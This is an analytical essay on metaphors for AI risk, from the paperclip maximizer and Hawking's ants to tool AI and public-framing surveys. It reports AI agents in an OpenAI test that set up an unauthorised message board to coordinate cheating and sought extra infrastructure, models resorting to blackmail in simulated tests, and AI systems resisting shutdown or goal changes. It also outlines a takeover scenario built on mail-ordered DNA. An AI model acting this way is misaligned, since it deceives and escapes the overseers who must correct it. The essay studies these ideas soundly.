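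The same argument can be made with a different goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026 without any such takeover. Minsky's reasoning may be sound for a problem that needs a planet's worth of computing, but an agent has reason to seize resources only if it expects them to help.

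Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips might still seek unlimited resources to make sure it had succeeded, whereas a limited target made Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump much less dangerous. Suppose that after one count the AI estimates a 1% chance that something is wrong with its 32 paperclips, and that each further count cuts this chance to a tenth of what it was, first to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If counting has no downside for the AI, counting again is always better than stopping, and more machines allow more counts.

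Bostrom says this holds only if the extra effort has no relevant downside for the AI. If its goal also included a penalty of 0.05 percentage points for each count, it would stop after the third. So a modest goal with a penalty for effort looks much safer than an unlimited one, provided that developers can get both the goal and the penalty into the system. They can't rely on doing that in the training version of the story.

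### A game, a joke and a charge against companies

In October 2017 the example became a browser game, "Universal Paperclips". Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by clicking a "Make Paperclip" button and spends the proceeds on automation. A program learns to play the stock market, "HypnoDrones" handle the advertising, and eventually the universe becomes a paperclip factory. A Business Insider writer admitted in *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* to having become "quickly addicted".

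The game follows the factory version, since it begins with a business that sells paperclips. It also illustrates the orthogonality thesis rather well, because an intelligent adult can spend an evening finding cleverer ways to raise a number they know is pointless. Most players eventually stop, though, because they also want other things.

Journalists adopted the paperclip maximizer as shorthand for the whole argument about AI risk. The Economist's article "Frankenstein's paperclips" called the scenario "apparently silly" but serious in its point. The silliness also makes it easy to mock. By Harris's account, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson answered that if an AI started making too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine being the one in the box, with a gun pointed at him by someone less intelligent. In that position,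 Tyson would hardly begin by demanding money and an internet connection. This is a fair reply if the AI is clever enough to foresee the shotgun and hide its plans until the shotgun can no longer stop it, but Tyson's plan would work against a weaker system.

Other writers have used the story to criticise business. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* reports the science fiction writer Charles Stross's view that the world is already full of paperclip maximizers, in the form of companies that maximise their stock price regardless of the harm to people or the environment. Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, has suggested that people in Silicon Valley find the scenario believable because they know companies that behave this way. Used like this, the example is about present harms. It can even serve as an argument that worrying about superintelligence is a mistake, since companies might make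 the planet uninhabitable first.

Companies illustrate instrumental convergence well. A bank and a shoe manufacturer have little in common, but both seek capital and resist being shut down. Companies are worse examples of an agent pursuing a single fixed goal, because the people who run them need a habitable planet, employees can refuse orders or leak information, and governments can fine or dissolve them. Those restraints often fail, but a superintelligence with no rivals would not face them at all.

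### Would an intelligent machine be so single-minded?

Yudkowsky has noticed that two kinds of people find the story absurd. People who admire intelligence can accept that an AI might become very powerful, but wonder why anything so clever would bother with paperclips. People who think of computers as lifeless can easily believe that one would make paperclips forever, but doubt that it could become powerful. The orthogonality thesis answers only the first objection. Answering the second requires evidence about what AI can do, and as of late 2026 there is a good deal of it.

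The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more careful objection in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). Barak likes the paperclip metaphor and reads it as a story about training, in which an AI ends up with a goal unrelated to what its creators wanted. The Midas story worries Barak less, because machine learning has familiar remedies for objectives pushed too far, such as stopping the training early. But Barak doubts that a highly intelligent system would pursue any one goal so fanatically that it would refuse to share even a galaxy. People have learned to diversify their investments and to be cautious about what they don't understand, and a smarter AI should know this too. Barak compares turning all of humanity's atoms into paperclips to burning all the fossil fuel on Earth for energy.

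Some commenters on LessWrong, where Barak also posted the essay, objected to the word "fanatically". They argued that a program that maximises a score may have no more choice than a solid-fuel rocket, which burns until its fuel is gone. Others pointed out that an AI can understand prudence and use it in the service of any goal. This second reply seems right, because a paperclip maximizer that diversified and kept reserves would last longer, but its caution would protect its paperclips rather than people.

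Barak makes a stronger argument using the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" hypothesis that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, with several competing goals and none dominant. Defenders of the paperclip story answer that their argument never depended on a single simple goal, because a superintelligence with a hundred desires would be no safer for people unless one of those desires was for something like human welfare. They also question the evidence for the hypothesis, because the people who judged how coherent various entities are disagreed widely.

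If the hypothesis is true, though, an AI with conflicting goals may be bad at carrying out a plan that takes years and requires deceiving everyone throughout. That would weaken the last row of the table, whatever the AI's goals were. Barak conceded in the discussion that a muddled superintelligence could still be an existential risk, most likely if people were a real threat to it. The disagreement is therefore about how AI systems behave as they become more capable, which researchers can study.

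Language models raise a further difficulty because nobody writes a utility function (a formula that ranks every outcome) into them. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that score well. This is a strong objection to the factory version, in which someone gives the machine a number to maximise, but a weaker one to the training version, in which a system picks up goals that nobody wrote down. Still, the models people use every day don't act as if they had one overriding purpose, and because they are trained on so much human writing, a completely arbitrary goal seems less likely than a distorted human one.

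The second idea has held up better. In 2026 researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. More than 1,200 AI agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be useful to the group later. The agents sought general-purpose resources even though they had ordinary test-taking goals.

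Some people also question whether a world of paperclips would be worthless. Yudkowsky used the example partly to answer people who thought that anything a superior intelligence created must be worthwhile. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, agrees that the result would be catastrophic for humanity, but suggests that rogue machines might escape from the production system, as viruses may have escaped from cells, and evolve into something like an ecosystem.

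The game and the memes show that the story spreads easily, but not that it persuades people. A survey experiment could measure its effect by comparing people given the factory version, the training version or no story. The 2020 NORC survey didn't measure this effect, because its one-sentence warning about the end of humanity didn't mention paperclips.

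## Machines that harm without malice: atoms, ants and gorillas

The paperclip maximizer would kill everyone without malice. Yudkowsky made this point in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), writing that an AI with the wrong goals "neither hates you, nor loves you" but is dangerous because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He had drafted the chapter by 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006).

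In the scenario that leads up to the line, an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, completing a year of thought every 31 seconds. It learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the results. The mixture forms microscopic machines, which build better ones, and after about a week the AI can rearrange matter on a huge scale. It doesn't need "marching robot armies". People survive only if its goal gives it a reason to spare them. Yudkowsky offered this as one path he could imagine, and said he might find a better one if he had thousands of years to think.

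A driver kills insects on the windscreen without bearing them any ill will. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI could also harm people without hostility, and the danger depends on whether its goals include people's welfare and how much it can do. A machine without feelings can still seem safe, because people usually judge how dangerous others are by how those others feel about them.

In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky restated the line in terms of opportunity cost, saying that a paperclip maximizer that leaves you alive gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some of Yudkowsky's other premises too "jargony" for him to know whether he agreed.

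Taken literally, the slogan about atoms describes a weak motive for killing people. Eight billion people at 60 kilograms each weigh about 480 million tonnes, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI would give up more by leaving people the land, water and energy they need. If it cared about people even slightly, it could easily spare their atoms, but it would have to care rather more to leave them a habitable planet.

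### Ants and gorillas

The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar point with ants in a Reddit question session, archived on 8 October 2015 as *Science AMA Series* (2015). A teacher of AI had asked about what he called "The Terminator Conversation", in which he tells students that the danger is unpredictable software, not an evil machine. In his reply, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Hawking agreed that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

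Hawking's ants are harmed because they live where a reservoir will be, not because anyone wants to use them. People seem more likely to come to harm this way than by being mined for their atoms. The reservoir is part of a green project, so the analogy also shows that pursuing a worthwhile goal can cause harm. But unlike the ants, who had no part in choosing the engineer, people build AI systems, can test them, and decide what to put them in charge of. Hawking's story begins after those decisions, when the engineer already has the power to flood the valley.

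Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Russell asked in his slides *AI: The Story So Far* whether gorillas are glad they created humans. He called this "the gorilla problem" in a TED talk, which his research centre announced in *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (CHAI, 2017). In the talk, some gorillas meet to discuss whether creating humans was a good idea and conclude that it was a terrible one.

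Unlike the ants, the gorillas are still alive, but they have lost control over what happens to them, and would have lost it even if every human were kind to them. People who hear only about atoms may assume that the argument is entirely about extinction. The gorilla problem shows that it is also about losing control. The joke depends on a fiction, though, because no gorilla ever decided to create humans; the two species evolved from a common ancestor. Bostrom notes that people, by contrast, have the advantage of making the first move.

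The general form of the comparison is the "second species" argument. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, sets it out in three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" surpasses them in those abilities, humans will lose control of the future; and AI will be that species. The page quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who often uses the argument when there is time for only two sentences but admits that it is "very far from airtight logic".

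AI Impacts lists several gaps in that logic. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them. Human power may also owe less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets people store what others have learned. This last objection seems the most serious as an account of human history, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because developers train AI systems on a large share of what people have written down, and one system can pass what it learns to another far faster than a parent can teach a child.

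The word "species" also suggests that AI evolved. In the same session, a biologist told Hawking that animals compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and that AI has not undergone such selection. Hawking accepted that a designed system could have any goals, but replied that a very intelligent one would probably still seek survival and resources. His reply restates the instrumental convergence thesis, which is a better argument than the analogy. The thesis applies only to systems that pursue goals over time, whereas "species" suggests that every AI must want to live.

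Comparing AI to a species also suggests that all AIs would be on one side of a conflict. But rival companies and governments run different AI systems, which might compete with one another or help their owners against other people. The atoms line leaves this out because it imagines a single all-powerful AI. Still, loggers, farmers and hunters who had never met took the gorillas' forests bit by bit, so the lack of a common plan would not by itself make a world of many AIs safe.

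Others doubt that humans and machines will be two separate sides. IEET, a technology think tank, published a critique of Bostrom's argument on the grounds that it depends on a sharp line between humans and machines and leaves out cyborgs. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, accepted the species comparison in a 2017 blog post. He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger of humans and machines is "probably our best-case scenario".

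Yudkowsky was wary of such comparisons from the start. His 2008 chapter lists three families of unreliable metaphors for what a smarter-than-human AI could do. These liken AI to a human genius, a future civilisation or another species. He thought the species metaphors were the closest of the three but useless for working out detailed stories, since a wolf cannot imagine how a gun works. He also warned that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

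The same chapter describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996), which suggests that people find it hard to imagine a nonhuman mind without human traits. They told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, many treated Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. They made the same mistake about God, more often, even though they firmly believed that God had no such limits. So people who hear that an AI "doesn't hate you" may still imagine it as a person who does.

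### The tiger cub and the mother

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that humanity is like someone with a "really cute tiger cub". He said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. He put the risk that AI will eventually take control from humans at 10% to 20%.

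The tiger cub analogy counters a common reason for complacency about AI, that today's chatbots seem helpful and harmless. A cub's good behaviour tells its owner little about how the adult will behave. But a cub differs from AI in two ways. Everyone knows what a cub grows into because there have been many tigers, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. A cub also grows by itself if its owner feeds it, while AI systems become more powerful because companies spend enormous sums on building the next one, which they could decide not to do.

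Four months later, in a speech on 12 August 2025, Hinton said, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," as reported in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. According to Fortune (2025), the only example he could give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby. As a remedy, he therefore wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. The philosopher Michael Prinzing had already suggested instructing an AI to love humanity, to avoid goals that it could fulfil in a perverse way.

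Hinton's proposal follows from the atoms line. If the danger is that AI neither hates nor loves people, then making it love them as a mother loves her baby would remove the danger. But the proposal also gives up on people staying in charge, and many listeners may balk at that. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Humanity would also remain dependent permanently, while a baby grows up. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it", ABC 17 News reported.

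Calling maternal care an "instinct" makes it sound easier to reproduce than it is. Evolution produced it because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. Nobody knows how to train an equivalent into a machine and confirm that it is there.

EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton himself questioned whether the maternal instinct would last in systems able to rewrite their own code. He had earlier argued in Las Vegas that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. The paperclip maximizer resists a change of goal in the same way. Here that resistance would protect people, but only if developers get the instinct right the first time, because an AI with a slightly wrong version would resist changes to that too.

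Hinton still uses both images, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) shows, and has added another, "alien beings". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) covers his reply to criticism from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and he repeated the phrase to Channel 4 News in November. "Alien" avoids suggesting that AI has an animal's instincts. But companies build AI systems, and listeners who picture an alien arriving from elsewhere, or a second species, may forget to ask who is making the AI.

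### Is it like *The Terminator*?

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. People who warn about AI have insisted for years that they mean something else, and the forum writer skluug collected examples. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a 2021 podcast that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because listeners find the idea ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris called it "a cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who illustrate every article with pictures of the Terminator.

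Skluug thinks these denials are wrong about the film. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts because they plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. These machines kill to protect themselves or their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. Harris and Piper may have been thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program does express disgust at humanity.

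Hinton's recent warnings support skluug's reading. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that even without a human villain, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Skynet reasons in much the same way. The anthill analogy describes a different danger, because the engineer who floods the valley isn't trying to stop the ants from interfering. The phrase "harm without malice" therefore covers both an AI that ignores people and one that deliberately kills them because they might switch it off.

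Skluug concedes that time travel is silly and that the war in the films is far too even, since a superintelligence would not give the heroes a chance. The essay calls the second point a reason to say "worse than Terminator". It objects to the denials mainly on grounds of honesty, because someone who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone will sound confused or evasive. Skluug also argues that fiction can help a cause, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how two asteroid films in the 1990s coincided with political support for tracking asteroids. But a comet's recent collision with Jupiter was also in the news, so the films may deserve only part of the credit.

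Many academics object to the comparison for nearly the opposite reason. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other science fiction example, followed by HAL. They felt that the dominant stories, whether of doom or of AI solving everything, mislead the public and distract it from issues such as surveillance, bias and corporate power. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Several also complained that films often don't show the designers and operators, so the machine takes the blame.

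Piper and Yudkowsky worry that the film leads people to dismiss a real danger. Most of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry, that it leads people to believe in an absurd one, since almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. Explaining that an AI could kill people without hating them could answer Piper's concern, but not theirs. One interviewee called it "absolute nonsense" that AI could substitute for humans, because it could do only narrow tasks, but AI is no longer limited in that way.

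The interviews are evidence only of what these scholars believe about the public. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the stories themselves and that their participants spoke as insiders. Nobody in this dispute has measured whether the Terminator comparison makes a warning less credible. The 2020 NORC experiment, which used pictures of film villains, comes closest, but it measured support for AI rather than belief in the risk.

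I think skluug has the better case about the film. Saying "It wouldn't need to hate us" is a useful way to correct what many people remember of the story, but saying "It's nothing like that" is false if the speaker fears that AI will kill people to avoid being switched off.

### Eleven arguments put to the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the most direct test of the second species argument. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the texts were arguments from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was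 a control, which was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

| Argument | Claim in brief | How far it raised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would hate | Among the most |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention and spread of other dangerous technologies | Among the most |
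| Speed | Events move too fast for people to control | Among the most |
| Second species | AI dominates humans as humans dominate animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue goals that are bad for people | Middle |
| Inferiority | People hand over most decisions to better decision-makers | Middle |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | Among the least |
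| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies harmful competition | Among the least |
| Large impacts | Big changes bring big risks | Among the least |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music | Third from last |
| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction or similar a real chance, such as 5% | Least |

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and AI Impacts was surprised that people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise for the ten real arguments was "about 1.3%", which probably means 1.3 percentage points, since people answered in percentages. If it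 meant 1.3% of the average estimate, which was 24%, the rise would be only about 0.3 points.

Either way, the effect is small. By a rough calculation, if each person who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least as large as 20% against 15% among 500 people would appear about 6% of the time. The 1.3 is a change from before to after, not a difference from the control group, and at least one real argument besides expert opinion did worse than the text about music. The fall with counterarguments was more lopsided, but it involved few people, and they took part in a different round from those who saw no counterarguments.

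How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The answer format can therefore affect the results of any poll that reports the public's "probability of doom".

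AI Impacts calls the study "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Even the main round had only about 45 people per text, assuming an even split, which is too few to rank the texts reliably. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music came third, perhaps because some people meant only that it was a good argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

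Subject to those cautions, the second species argument did moderately well. The texts that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI or events running out of control, rather than AI as a rival to humanity. But AI Impacts tested a numbered argument about animals, and a speaker who talks about gorillas or tiger cubs might get a different response.

The most surprising result is that the appeal to expert opinion failed, since campaigners use it so often. A commenter on the post suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many readers had started with higher estimates. Someone who had guessed 24% could reasonably find the experts' figure reassuring.

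## "Just a tool" and the images set against it

People who find talk of gorillas and tiger cubs exaggerated often reply that AI is just a tool. As a description, the phrase means that an AI system has no aims of its own, so the people who build and use it are responsible for whatever it does. As a design proposal, it means that developers should build AI that advises people and leaves them to act. The two meanings don't fit together well, because proposing to build AI as a tool implies that it could be something else.

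Calling AI "just a tool" also combines the claim that it has no aims with the claim that people are responsible for what it does. Both claims are true of a hammer, but the second can be true without the first. A dog has aims, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. So people who want to hold companies responsible for AI needn't insist that it has no aims.

People who explain AI risk need to say whom they hold responsible. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, reports that Americans tend to see technology as an objective tool for making life easier. When it causes harm, they blame the person using it rather than the company that made it, and they underestimate the need for regulation. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from saying "It's just a tool."

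### Tool AI as a design

The design proposal is usually traced to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who made it in a May 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users can but only displays them, leaving the user to decide whether to drive. More powerful software could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent would first calculate which action best achieves a goal. The tool would then show the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent would carry out the action. If Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had been a tool in this sense, the user would have seen the gas explosion proposed on a screen and rejected it.

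One objection is that some plans are too big for people to check. This also applies to Bostrom's genie that describes its plans in advance. Another objection is that useful tools get turned into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Suppose that fixing a software fault takes 200 small steps and that a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals alone take 100 minutes, so a company that drops them will fix its software sooner than one that keeps them.

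The conversion is also easy. A program can prompt a language model for the next step, carry out that step, feed the result back to the model and repeat. Hobbyists were doing this with GPT-4 within weeks of its release in March 2023.

People have still kept reviving the proposal. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested meeting people's needs with many specialised AI services instead of one general agent. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. The same year, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called for powerful tool AI instead of autonomous general systems.

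By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tool AI may still be possible and safe, but to adopt it, companies would now have to give up products they already sell, which they are unlikely to do unless governments make them.

### The stochastic parrot

The best-known image for playing down what language models do is the "stochastic parrot". It comes from the March 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are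 used to fluent text having a person behind it. The paper became famous partly because Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over it a few months before it was published, though Google said she had resigned.

Calling AI a parrot denies that it understands language, but not that it can do harm. A model that repeats slurs to millions of people does damage whether or not it understands them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns about energy use, biased training data that nobody has properly examined, and extremists' use of convincing generated text.

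Later users of the phrase often took it as a prediction that language models would never produce anything new, and that prediction has failed. A system contributed part of November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not have copied because its training data contained no such proof. Philosophers can still argue about whether such a system grasps meaning, but people who think of it as a parrot will underestimate what it can do.

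### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a much fuller defence of the tool view by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

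Their argument is largely about how slowly new technology is adopted. After researchers improve a model, companies have to build products with it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years from the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already suspected an infection.

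Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. For such risks they rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want governments to invest in AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, wider rewards for people who report software flaws, better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

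They oppose restricting which models companies can release. They think such controls gain a few months at most, because rivals soon catch up, and governments would then have to keep tightening them. But they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They have a long list of things for governments to do, even if the word "normal" in their slogan suggests otherwise.

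Resilience would help against some misbehaving AI systems as well as against criminals, since a well-defended power grid is harder for either to attack. The essay is weaker on agents, because it described unreliability as a major barrier to useful ones and that barrier is now much lower. Its comparison with the history of factory motors also doesn't easily account for the OpenAI agents that set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people designed the test and gave the agents their access. That would make those people responsible, as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog, but it wouldn't settle whether the agents were under control.

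The law review site Jotwell admires "AI as normal technology" as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" but expects people to misinterpret it, as some already have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They find this strange because their thesis doesn't depend on how good any one product is. A critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it isn't evidence against the thesis.

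### Monsters, gods and digital species

Other images make AI seem larger and stranger. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, and then drew it again with a smiley face attached. The monster represents the model after training on a vast amount of text, and the smiley face represents the further training that makes its answers polite. The point is that polite answers reveal little about the system that produces them. Tetraspace told the New York Times that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks quite differently from people, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar point when he says that AI should stand for "alien intelligence". Neither image requires AI to be evil, though the shoggoth looks menacing. In Lovecraft's story, the shoggoths' makers bred them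 as tools for heavy labour, but the shoggoths later rebelled.

The investor Ian Hogarth popularised "God-like AI" in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, which warned that companies were racing towards a finish line without knowing what lay beyond it. He also used the shoggoth and *Jurassic Park*. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner argues that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come to mind, and that experts and the public both turn to fiction because history has few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world.

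Some images that make AI seem more powerful are meant favorably. Comparisons to a second species are usually used to argue that humanity could lose control, but Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, used one to help describe a product. In a 2024 TED talk, he suggested that people think of AI as a new "digital species", and he meant this mostly as good news because he expected its members to become companions.

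### The comparisons people choose for themselves

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors.

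Tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, made up 10% of answers, as did brains. Search engines made up 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Only 1% of people compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief. Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4%, although they were not among the common answers in the 2020 NORC survey. People who mentioned a genie were mostly thinking of its seemingly magical abilities, so people may be familiar with the comparison without connecting it to the lesson about careless wishes.

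Metaphors that treated AI as human-like became 34% more common over the period. More people compared it to a teacher, friend or assistant, and fewer to a computer or search engine. The share who called it a tool showed no clear trend.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor automatically for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI seem. A language model measured human-likeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The warmth scores are rather crude, since "It grinds my gears" counted as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Still, on average, people whose metaphors scored higher for warmth and competence trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Those who gave more human-like metaphors also trusted it slightly more.

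People who compared AI to a god also trusted it more and were more willing to use it, so some listeners may take "God-like AI" as a compliment when it is meant as a warning. People who chose "thief" trusted AI less, but only 57 people chose it. All these results are correlations, so the study can't show whether hearing the word "friend" would make anyone trust AI more.

Cheng and colleagues worry that human-like images make people trust AI too much, so they suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". Other critics say the same kind of language makes people fear AI too much. It might do both, to different people, but testing that would require an experiment.

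### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

The FrameWorks Institute wanted to shift people's attention from a robot takeover to bias. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves. Each wave had a control group, and everyone else read a short message. The institute didn't publish the results until 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through the surveys, so the respondents knew much less about chatbots than people do now.

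The FrameWorks Institute recommends two metaphors drawn from sound: AI "echoes" the biases in its training data and "amplifies" them by applying them to more people. According to its methods supplement, a message that AI echoes the interests of the powerful increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group. An echo message that didn't mention power increased agreement by only 1.75%, which could easily be due to chance. An amplification message reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%.

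These effects are modest, and the third wave alone compared 14 messages on several outcomes, so a few comparisons would probably have reached statistical significance by chance. The surveys also asked about policies, such as letting people sue companies whose AI causes harm, but FrameWorks Institute reports no survey result on policy support. Because the metaphors were about bias, the results don't show which images make people worry about losing control of AI.

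In interviews and focus groups run by the FrameWorks Institute, people read that AI finds patterns in data "but it isn't aware or conscious like humans are". Some had said beforehand that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over, and the statement seemed to reassure them. The institute counts this as a success because the conversation moved on to what people can control. It also warns that the statement may lead people to conclude that a machine without human failings must be objective.

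The statement calmed people by denying that AI is conscious, but this reassurance isn't justified because the main argument for the danger doesn't assume consciousness. The paperclip maximizer, for example, needs to be good at planning but doesn't need to be conscious. The focus groups also had only 36 members in all, and there was no control group.

### A direct test of tool wording

Writers can make AI sound less human by changing the verbs, without adding a claim such as that AI isn't conscious. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this makes a difference. They edited published articles about large language models or recommendation systems into two versions each. In the human-like version, AI acts for itself, as in "AI is crafting content". The plain version uses less human verbs or presents AI as something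 people use, as in "AI is being used to produce content". The study is therefore close to a direct test of the tool framing.

The researchers recruited 900 Americans without a computer science background through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers kept the 815 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. Of these, 97 had read a "doomsday" packet, which combined an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests.

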